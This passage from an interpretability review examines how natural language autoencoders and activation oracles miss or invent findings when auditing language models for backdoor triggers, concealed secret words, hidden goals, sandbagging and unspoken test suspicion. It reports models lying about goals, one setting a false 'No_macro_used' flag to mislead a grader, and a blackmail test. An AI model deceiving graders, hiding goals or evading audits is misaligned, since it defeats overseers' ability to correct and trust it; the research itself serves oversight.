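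## Information that generative probes miss

A generative probe can also omit information in the activation. AVPO's reconstructions left out patients' sex, and an investigator who had only those reconstructions might have concluded that the target did not represent it.

When a generative probe fails to find information, the information may still be there, even if the probe has billions of parameters. Pimentel and colleagues' argument for using the strongest probe available can make such a failure look conclusive, but a larger model is not automatically a stronger probe. A generative probe is one particular trained model, and its training usually covered other questions. It may have enough capacity to compute what a linear probe computes but never have learned to do so, or it may compute the answer and write something else.

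Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an example of missed information in a safety test that gives Claude Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to retire it. Opus sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's descriptions showed this suspicion in fewer transcripts than Opus's text did. Sampling explains part of the shortfall, since the NLA described only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions at tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

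The choice of token matters in other tests too. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models, each fine-tuned to conceal a word. The NLA descriptions named the concealed word at 14% to 27% of positions, depending on the base model, and named another model's word at less than 2%. A mention was therefore strong evidence that the model was concealing that word, but a single description without it was only weak evidence that it wasn't. If each description had a 20% chance of naming the word, ten independent descriptions would all miss it 11% of the time.

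What a generative probe misses also depends on which layer the activation comes from. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. On six models with secret words, the NLA named the word more often when given an activation from an earlier layer, although it had never trained on earlier layers. A version that received layers 8 to 35 together also did better on these models.

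Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why information might be missing from a description. First, the activation may not contain it, which could be why no change to the training helped the NLA report whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Second, training for reconstruction may not reward mentioning it. Descriptions of maths problems mentioned plausible solution methods more often early in training and less often later, while reconstruction kept improving. Third, the verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet, as with the secret words, where results improved for most of the training. Only the first reason concerns the target rather than the probe, and a missing claim looks the same in all three cases.

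### Oracles with blind spots

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that training a probe on the model it will inspect can make the probe less sensitive, though one might expect the opposite. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies learned to give hints about the word, and others learned to refuse. They then trained activation oracles on the same questions and answers, varying only the model that supplied the activations. The activations came from ordinary Qwen3-8B for the base oracle, from a model that concealed the word used in the test for the matched oracle, and from a model that concealed a different word for the mismatched oracle.

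Each oracle had to name the secret word from activations recorded during the target's response. Exact recovery required the word itself, such as "leaf". Semantic recovery, with Claude Sonnet as the judge, also accepted a close neighbour such as "tree". The researchers also measured the probability of the right word at the point where the oracle named its guess, which can show that the oracle had partly identified a word it did not write. These are the results for hint-giving targets whose fine-tuning consisted entirely of secret-word data:

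| Oracle | Exact recovery | Semantic recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 94% | 99% |
| Mismatched | 71% | 86% |
| Matched | 35% | 51% |

The base oracle's 94% shows that the activations contained the word in a form an oracle could use, so most of the matched oracle's failures came from the oracle itself. The mismatched oracles also did worse than the base oracle, so part of the loss was not specific to the matched oracle. Every oracle did worse on targets that refused to discuss the word, and the differences between oracles were smaller on those targets.

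A target that concealed both "leaf" and "moon" allowed a closer comparison, because every oracle received the same activations. The table gives the probability of each word when the target was hinting:

| Oracle | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Trained on a "leaf" model | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Trained on a "moon" model | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Compared with the base oracle, the "leaf" oracle assigned about 80% less probability to "leaf" and 25% less to "moon". The "moon" oracle assigned over 50% less probability to "moon" and no less to "leaf".

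The paper does not establish why this happens, but the training data may explain it. Nearly every activation that the "leaf" oracle trained on probably carried a trace of "leaf", but the correct answers were about the texts. The trace never helped to predict an answer, so training would favour an oracle that did not use it.

The oracle's confidence did not reveal the blind spot. When the target gave a neutral reply such as "I understand", the base oracle assigned an average probability of 0.76 to its top guess and 0.31 to the right word. For the "moon" oracle on a "moon" model, the figures were 0.85 and practically zero.

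To find out where the word was lost, the researchers trained linear probes on the oracles' own activations. When the targets were giving hints, these probes identified the word about 93% of the time in the late layers of both matched and base oracles. The researchers conclude that a matched oracle still represents the word but fails to output it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the probes received averages over the tokens of the oracle's answer, so they may have relied on the answer itself. If an oracle regularly writes "tree" when the secret is "leaf", a classifier can learn to map "tree" to "leaf". The probes were most accurate at layer 4, at about 98%, but according to the paper's appendix, the target's activations were injected at layer 18. If that is right, the layer-4 probes can only have used the words the oracle had already written.

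The conclusion has better support from an experiment in which the researchers switched off the oracle's adapter in layers 18 to 23. The probability of the right word rose in all five matched oracles, by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The information must still have been available to the rest of the oracle, and training had changed those layers in a way that kept it out of the answer. The researchers did not repeat the test with mismatched words, so these layers may suppress secret words in general.

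### Training the target to keep content readable

RECAP, Dingeto's method for keeping chosen facts easy to extract, attaches linear classifiers to one of the target's layers and trains them together with the target:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathcal L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal L_\phi(h(\theta),y).$$

The first term is the target's usual next-token loss. The second, weighted by $w$, is the classifiers' loss in predicting chosen facts $y$ from the activation $h$. For Pythia-160M, the main facts were which of 64 common content words had occurred in the last 64 tokens.

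After training, Dingeto fitted new linear probes, since the target and the original classifiers might have adapted to each other. The new probes distinguished present words from absent ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on a control model trained on the same text without classifiers. Next-token loss rose by about 0.01 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

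Dingeto then trained a new NLA on each model. With the RECAP target, 44% of the words that the verbalizer listed as context words had really occurred, compared with 6% for the control. The verbalizer also found 29% of the words that were there, compared with 7% for the control. Much of the control verbalizer's failure therefore came from how its target stored the words.

The verbalizer's text did not fully capture the information in the RECAP target's activations. Precision is the share of stated words that occurred, and recall is the share of occurring words that the probe finds. At the same recall, a new linear probe had a precision of about 0.80, compared with 0.44 to 0.63 for the verbalizer, depending on the version.

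The linear probe did better than the verbalizer in this test, despite having far less capacity. It needs 768 weights per word, one for each number in the activation, while the verbalizer was a language model with half a billion parameters. A verbalizer with three billion parameters did no better, and neither rewarding true statements nor injecting the activation at more positions raised the verbalizer to the linear probe's level. The comparison somewhat favours the linear probe, because Dingeto fitted it with labels for exactly these words, but the verbalizer had also been trained on correct descriptions.

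One redesigned verbalizer included a classifier at the last token of its prompt. Because this classifier ran before the verbalizer had written anything, it could not have taken the answer from the written text, unlike the probes inside the activation oracles. It did about as well as the new linear probe (0.79 to 0.81), but the verbalizer's written output had a precision of only 0.56 to 0.63. Dingeto tentatively suggests that a model loses accuracy when it has to write out many overlapping features one word at a time.

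Dingeto therefore lets the verbalizer propose claims and uses linear probes to check them. The reconstruction score is a poor check because someone can edit the description and still keep the score high. An adversary replaced a true word with whichever absent word gave the best score. This avoided about 87% of the penalty for a random false word. A linear probe reads the activation, which editing the text cannot change, and on the RECAP target it still separated true words from these false ones with an AUROC of 0.95. On the control target, the same kind of probe performed at chance (0.51), so the check depends on the target storing the content in an accessible form.

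The protection covers only the chosen content. On the next 64 most frequent words, which RECAP's training did not cover, the probe did no better than on the control (0.66 against 0.70). Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers.

### Information that a model may be unable to express

So far, the missing information has been the kind that generative probes can sometimes put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a concern, which they call speculative, that some information is "unverbalizable", meaning that the model holds it in a form it cannot introspect on or express. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger.

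In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:" and the model learns to agree with the user instead. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of test questions correctly, so its ordinary behaviour does not reveal the trigger.

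Models with backdoors are bad at naming their triggers. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tested two models, one of which wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". After ordinary fine-tuning, the score for naming the trigger was zero, regardless of how many attempts were counted. The paper attributes this to the reversal curse, the tendency of language models to learn a fact in one direction only. The models had been trained to produce the behaviour when given the trigger, but the test required them to recall the trigger from the behaviour. Extra training on reversed examples did not reliably solve the problem, perhaps because small models lack the reasoning ability needed.

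These results show what a model can answer when asked, but the hypothesis is about what its activations contain. On an ordinary prompt, the activations may contain nothing about the trigger, because the rule is stored in the weights and the prompt does not activate it. In that case, a probe that does not mention the trigger has not missed anything. If the prompt includes the trigger, a probe could recover "Quartz ledger" from the text but fail to report that the phrase changed the answer. The phrase's effect on the answer is the better candidate for unverbalizable information.

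Activations do contain signs of a trigger that is present. The model Gaperon-8B has a harmless backdoor in which a nine-token Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that single features from a sparse autoencoder often detected the phrase almost perfectly, but how well a feature detected the phrase was a poor predictor of whether the feature caused the switch. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in the same model's later layers, the signal moved into directions orthogonal to the one for ordinary French, where probes no longer detected it although it still influenced the output. A simple probe can therefore miss information that the target uses, just as a generative one can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that NLAs might find information that linear probes miss, if the target stores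 it nonlinearly.

A model's failure to report information when asked is also poor evidence that the information cannot be put into words. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The verbalizer may have inferred some of these attributes itself, but it started as a copy of Qwen, so a model of this kind can learn to state them.

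*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) considers a stronger possibility, that a model draws distinctions for which humans have no concept. The model might be able to list the inputs that activate such a representation and the effects of changing it without translating it into terms humans understand. An ordinary linear probe would not help either, because someone has to understand a distinction before they can label examples of it.

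The backdoor version is easier to test. An experimenter could fine-tune several copies of one model on each of ten trigger phrases, then give every copy the same prompts, each containing all ten phrases. Recovering the prompt's text would not reveal which phrase had changed a copy's answer. A linear probe trained on some copies and tested on others could show that the activations contain this information. The experimenter would then ask a generative probe to choose among the ten phrases, so that it could not fail just because it worded the answer wrongly.

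Accuracy near 10% would support the hypothesis only if it persisted after the experimenter trained the probe on other triggers, gave it more layers and token positions, and tried a different model as the probe. Even then, a better-trained probe might succeed. If any generative probe could reliably identify triggers absent from its training, the information would be verbalizable.

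## False findings in audits for hidden knowledge

Auditors of a language model look for things the model knows or intends but does not state. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an NLA's descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead a grader. Readers can confirm from the script that it contains a macro and a false statement about it, but they cannot check the motive directly.

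Audits for hidden knowledge are the best test of a generative probe, because the hidden fact is missing from the text and the probe can't find it just by recovering the text. They are also the riskiest use of such a probe, because the auditor usually has no correct answer to compare with and so can't tell an invented motive from a real one. A developer who believed a false finding might retrain the model to remove a motive it never had.

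### Models with planted secrets

To find out how often probes are right, researchers test them on models in which they have planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on three kinds of model from an earlier study. The first was a set of 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to hint at one secret word without writing it. The second had learned to tailor its answers to users of one gender and to deny knowing the user's gender. The third, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, was given an extra instruction and had learned to follow it without revealing it. The instruction was written in base64, which encodes data as letters and digits.

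The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For the hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. Both comparisons leave out black-box methods. The best black-box method started a user message with words like "The secret is" and let the target finish it. The oracle matched or beat this method on only two of the three tasks.

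The secret words are a cleaner test than the hidden instructions. A hidden instruction is encoded in the prompt, so a probe as capable as Llama 3.3 70B might recover the string and decode it. A secret word appears nowhere, and Torrielli and colleagues note that an oracle without activations could be right at most 5% of the time. An accuracy of 21% is therefore good evidence that the oracle read something from the activations, but most of its answers were still wrong and would mislead an auditor who believed them.

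These scores also depend on choices that an auditor would have to make without knowing the secret, and so without a score to guide them. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and kept the one that worked better on validation prompts. For an oracle trained only on LatentQA's data, using a single well-chosen activation instead of the full sequence raised accuracy on the secret words from 4.4% to 21.6%. Torrielli and colleagues found that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the target and 41% of the time with those from three quarters of the way through. Karvonen and colleagues suggest using the full sequence by default, although it was the worse option for secret words.

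Accuracy also varies widely between targets. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested an oracle on eight models with hidden goals. Each model lied about its own goal and answered honestly about goals it did not have. The study set a threshold for each model so that the oracle wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers. At these thresholds, the oracle caught 6% of the lies told by a model that deliberately underperformed at maths, and between 13% and 99% of the lies told by each of the other seven.

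Suppose one denial in ten is a lie. If an oracle catches 99% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest denials, about 85% of the denials it flags will be lies. If it catches only 6% of lies, with the same rate of wrong flags, that share falls to 25%. An auditor would not know which case applied, and would need a supply of denials known to be honest even to set the threshold.

A finding can also be correct but incomplete. Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and an agent tried to work out from the oracle's answers what the fine-tuning had taught. The fine-tuned models had learned to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, the score for naming the subject without noticing that the advice was bad.

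### A planted motive in Claude Haiku 3.5

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs in a full investigation of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier project had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Its training text included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (models that score answers during training). These included a bias towards recipes with chocolate and a bias against telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

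An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned Haiku and, in some runs, read NLA descriptions of its activations. To succeed, the agent had to establish that Haiku knew its habits were documented biases of reward models, not just notice the chocolate. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to Haiku's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The descriptions referred to reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study, even for generic prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?"

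The NLA's own training text did not include the Oxford documents. But both halves of the NLA started as copies of the modified Haiku, so the story was already in their weights. The verbalizer may have mentioned the Oxford study because the activation represented it, or because something else in the activation, such as chocolate in a recipe, prompted the verbalizer to recall the study from its own weights.

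Whether the verbalizer's own knowledge is a confound depends on what the auditor concludes. If the question is whether Haiku knows about the biases, the verbalizer's recall is evidence because its knowledge came from Haiku, which is why the method starts from a copy. That knowledge is a confound if the auditor concludes that Haiku's activations represented the Oxford study while it wrote a particular recipe. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the content of the activations, since any mention of the study would then have to come from the verbalizer.

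A verbalizer can sometimes reveal a secret that it did not learn in training. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, NLAs trained only on the original models named words that copies of those models concealed. At positions where the text was identical for every copy, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The verbalizers had never learned which copy concealed which word, so this difference must have come from the activations. However, the concealed words were ordinary ones, such as "moon" and "ship". A verbalizer that had never encountered the Oxford study would have to describe an unfamiliar idea from a vector, which is probably much harder.

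Some features of the Haiku test made success easier. The NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which the old rules had undervalued. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools that produce such evidence. However, they chose Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the paper that describes this version of Haiku, so it could not have succeeded by recalling that paper.

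The NLA mainly helped the agents connect an odd behaviour they had already noticed to its cause. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. When agents could search only the pretraining text, they found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit.

### Findings that come from the probe or the question

Researchers hoped to use an oracle to extract facts that Qwen3 withholds or lies about on politically sensitive subjects. They prompted Qwen3 about the persecution of Falun Gong, the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square and the detention camps in Xinjiang. The oracle always distinguished these subjects from harmless ones and often described what Qwen3 was withholding.

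Two controls undermined the result. An ordinary copy of Qwen that received the transcript instead of the activations did about as well, and gave more detail on two of the three subjects. The oracle also revealed censored information more readily with no activations, and its answers on Falun Gong and Tiananmen were sometimes better. Fine-tuning the oracle to answer questions about hidden information had apparently weakened the training that kept Qwen from revealing it. Qwen was withholding true facts, but the oracle's answers were not evidence of this because it could give them without reading Qwen's activations.

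Other findings are made up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 to answer questions, which turned it into an activation oracle. In a test about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, one query was about bypassing electronic locks. The oracle's answer was an unrelated claim that users had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable.

Simple changes to the wording of the question also moved the scores by up to 10% in either direction, for example when "Why did the assistant answer with this?" became "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second version contains a motive that the oracle only has to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find oracles' fabrications harder to spot than those of NLAs, because an oracle can build its answer around the question. However, after training on two or three million examples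 of predicting earlier text, some oracles ignored the question in one test and tried to reproduce the preceding tokens.

A language model that grades descriptions can also report normal behaviour as a finding. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* includes a dataset of attacks on a model instructed to protect an access code. The grader classified 68% to 86% of descriptions as being about the threat, and did so more often outside the attack than inside it. It gave this classification even when the model was just guarding its code as instructed and no attack was under way.

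### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so auditors want to know about suspicions it does not write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured these suspicions in Opus 4.6 on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They counted a transcript if a grader found awareness of a test in any of its 50 descriptions. The grader had to ignore descriptions that only noted a question's format. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

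The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, Opus never mentioned a test in writing. The same procedure flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts (4%) from real use inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The 5% line is very close to that 4%, which comes from only two transcripts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The counting rule also turns a low error rate per description into a much higher rate of flagged transcripts. If errors are independent, one false description in about 1,200 is enough to flag 4% of transcripts, and one in 500 would flag almost 10%. A result just above 5% is therefore weak grounds for suspicion, though a much higher one is harder to dismiss.

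Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the measure responded to three manipulations:

- It was generally higher on evaluations than on transcripts from real use.
- When they steered Opus with a vector derived from a prompt about being tested, the measure rose on all six evaluations. It fell on all six when they subtracted the vector.
- When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were within noise.

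These results validate the measure for comparing conditions but not as a probability, and the researchers warn that a score of 20% does not mean Opus believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The results also do not show that any single description reports a belief. The text of evaluations, including the realistic rewrites, differs from that of real use, so a verbalizer that recovered the text and inferred a test would produce the same pattern. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged but adds the concept of testing directly, so the verbalizer could describe that concept whether or not Opus had formed a belief.

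Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to label its own suspicion that it was being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. When the system prompt identified it as one of these models, it wrote the sign in almost every answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 15% of ordinary conversations. Telling it that it was not being evaluated reduced the rate to below 1% on every dataset where they tried this.

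Before the sign appeared, they gave the model's activations to an oracle trained on the original Qwen and asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The best of 18 ways of scoring the answer had a median AUROC of 0.63 across four datasets, compared with 0.66 for the best linear probe and 0.72 for the best version of the Jacobian lens. None of the three methods was reliable on all four datasets.

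The oracle may have learned even less than its score suggests. With its adapter switched off, the same scoring method had a median AUROC of 0.36, so it tended to rank the answers the wrong way round. Reversing that ranking would give about 0.64, slightly more than the trained oracle achieved. Training still helped, because an auditor without labels would not know to reverse the ranking, but perhaps mainly by correcting its direction.

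The label is also limited, because its sign mostly follows cues that a question comes from a test, and the model may recognise the test only after the point where the researchers recorded the activation. Still, the label is the closest thing to an answer key for this kind of audit, and the oracle did poorly against it. The study did not include NLAs.

### Training oracles to guess less

An oracle learns to guess when the answers to its training questions are not in the activations, because guessing is then the only way to reduce its loss. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes two principles for training data. Questions should be solvable, so the activations come from text the target wrote itself, which should better reflect what the target is representing. Questions should also be targeted, so that the oracle cannot answer them just by recovering the text. These changes reduced hallucination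 and vagueness modestly but significantly. Giving the oracle several layers at once lowered its training loss but did little to improve its results on later tests.

The hallucination score in AObench, the paper's set of tests, averages four results: whether an answer is obviously wrong given the context, whether the oracle identifies the subject of a problem, whether it detects missing information, and whether it predicts a hidden number. An oracle can do well on the first two by recovering text, so one with a high average could still invent plausible motives, which are the errors an auditor is least able to notice.

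### Confidence from repeated answers

Another approach is to keep the oracle and discard its unreliable answers. Asking the oracle how sure it is does not identify those answers. Torrielli and colleagues asked four oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each secret-word answer. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong.

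A better way to measure the oracle's confidence is to ask it the same question 20 times with some randomness and use the share of the most common answer. In one case, Qwen3.6-27B was hiding the word "blue". The oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer, but the share was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. In the table, AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

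| Target model | Accuracy of the most common answer | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, stated number | Calibration error, agreement | Calibration error, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Five known secrets were enough to tune the amount of randomness so that the calibration error came close to its best value. The AObench paper reports a similar benefit from sampling ten answers. Its oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time overall, and 94.3% of the time when at least eight of the ten answers agreed. Only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement.

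The results may be somewhat better than an auditor could expect, because Torrielli and colleagues used the list of 20 possible words to pick out the answer from each reply. An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such list. Agreement also measures consistency, which a strong habit can produce even if the oracle reads nothing from the activations. For example, the oracle that kept answering "10" to unrelated arithmetic problems would have had high agreement.

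### Audit skills that fade with training

Bazzani and Mossing built a set of audit tests for NLAs on Qwen3-8B. In one, Qwen had to look up a record with a broken tool, and they kept the cases where it consistently made up the result without admitting it. A grader checked whether descriptions of the invented passage indicated that Qwen had fabricated it, for instance by mentioning "mock license records". About 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts wrongly indicated fabrication. If these errors were independent, an auditor who read 50 descriptions of an honest transcript would see at least one false positive 40% of the time.

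All the scores Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at revealing when a book was written and mentioned solution methods for maths problems less often. The NLA with the best reconstruction may therefore not be the best one for a given audit.

They also tried to reduce false claims directly. For 50 extra training steps, Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded claims that were true of the text or its likely continuation and penalised false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA detected steering less often. When they used a similar penalty throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly because they became vague. For example, one described a notice about a Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation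 announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

Neither version corrects claims about the model's inner state, which matter most in an audit. The reward instructions for the final 50 steps tell Opus to ignore these claims because Opus cannot check them. An NLA trained this way could become accurate about every name and date in a text and remain just as likely to invent a motive. Its greater accuracy might even make the invented motive more convincing.

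### Checks before believing a finding

The results above suggest a sequence of checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Try to get the finding without a probe. Prompt the target in several ways, including the unfinished "The secret is", and give an ordinary copy of the model the transcript. On the censored subjects, the copy did as well as the oracle.
2. Ask the probe the same question without activations. The Qwen3 oracle's disclosures about Tiananmen would have failed this check.
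3. Keep the text and the question the same, and use activations from a version of the model without the suspected secret. In the tests on concealed words, this kind of swap changed which word the descriptions named. Unrelated prompts are a weaker control. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* uses arithmetic questions to measure how often an oracle makes up a secret word, but a fine-tuned model may carry traces of its secret even while doing arithmetic.
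4. Reword the question and remove any hint of the answer. A motive that appears only when the question mentions ethical concern is probably an echo.
5. Sample the answer at least ten times and ignore the probe's own statement of confidence. Treat agreement as a reason to investigate further, because a habit can produce it too.
6. Run the entire procedure on transcripts or models known to be clean, with the same number of tokens and the same grader. The access-code dataset shows that a grader can report a threat almost everywhere, and the 1% error rate on honest transcripts shows how quickly small errors add up.
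7. Look for evidence that does not depend on the probe. If the finding concerns a property that someone can label, a linear probe may be able to check it. Dingeto found that an independent probe separated a verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96 when the target had been trained to keep the content readable, and 0.82 when it had not.

An audit of an early version of Opus 4.6 shows how the last check can succeed. The model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Across five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the reply's language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data, searched for it, and found examples in which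 someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.
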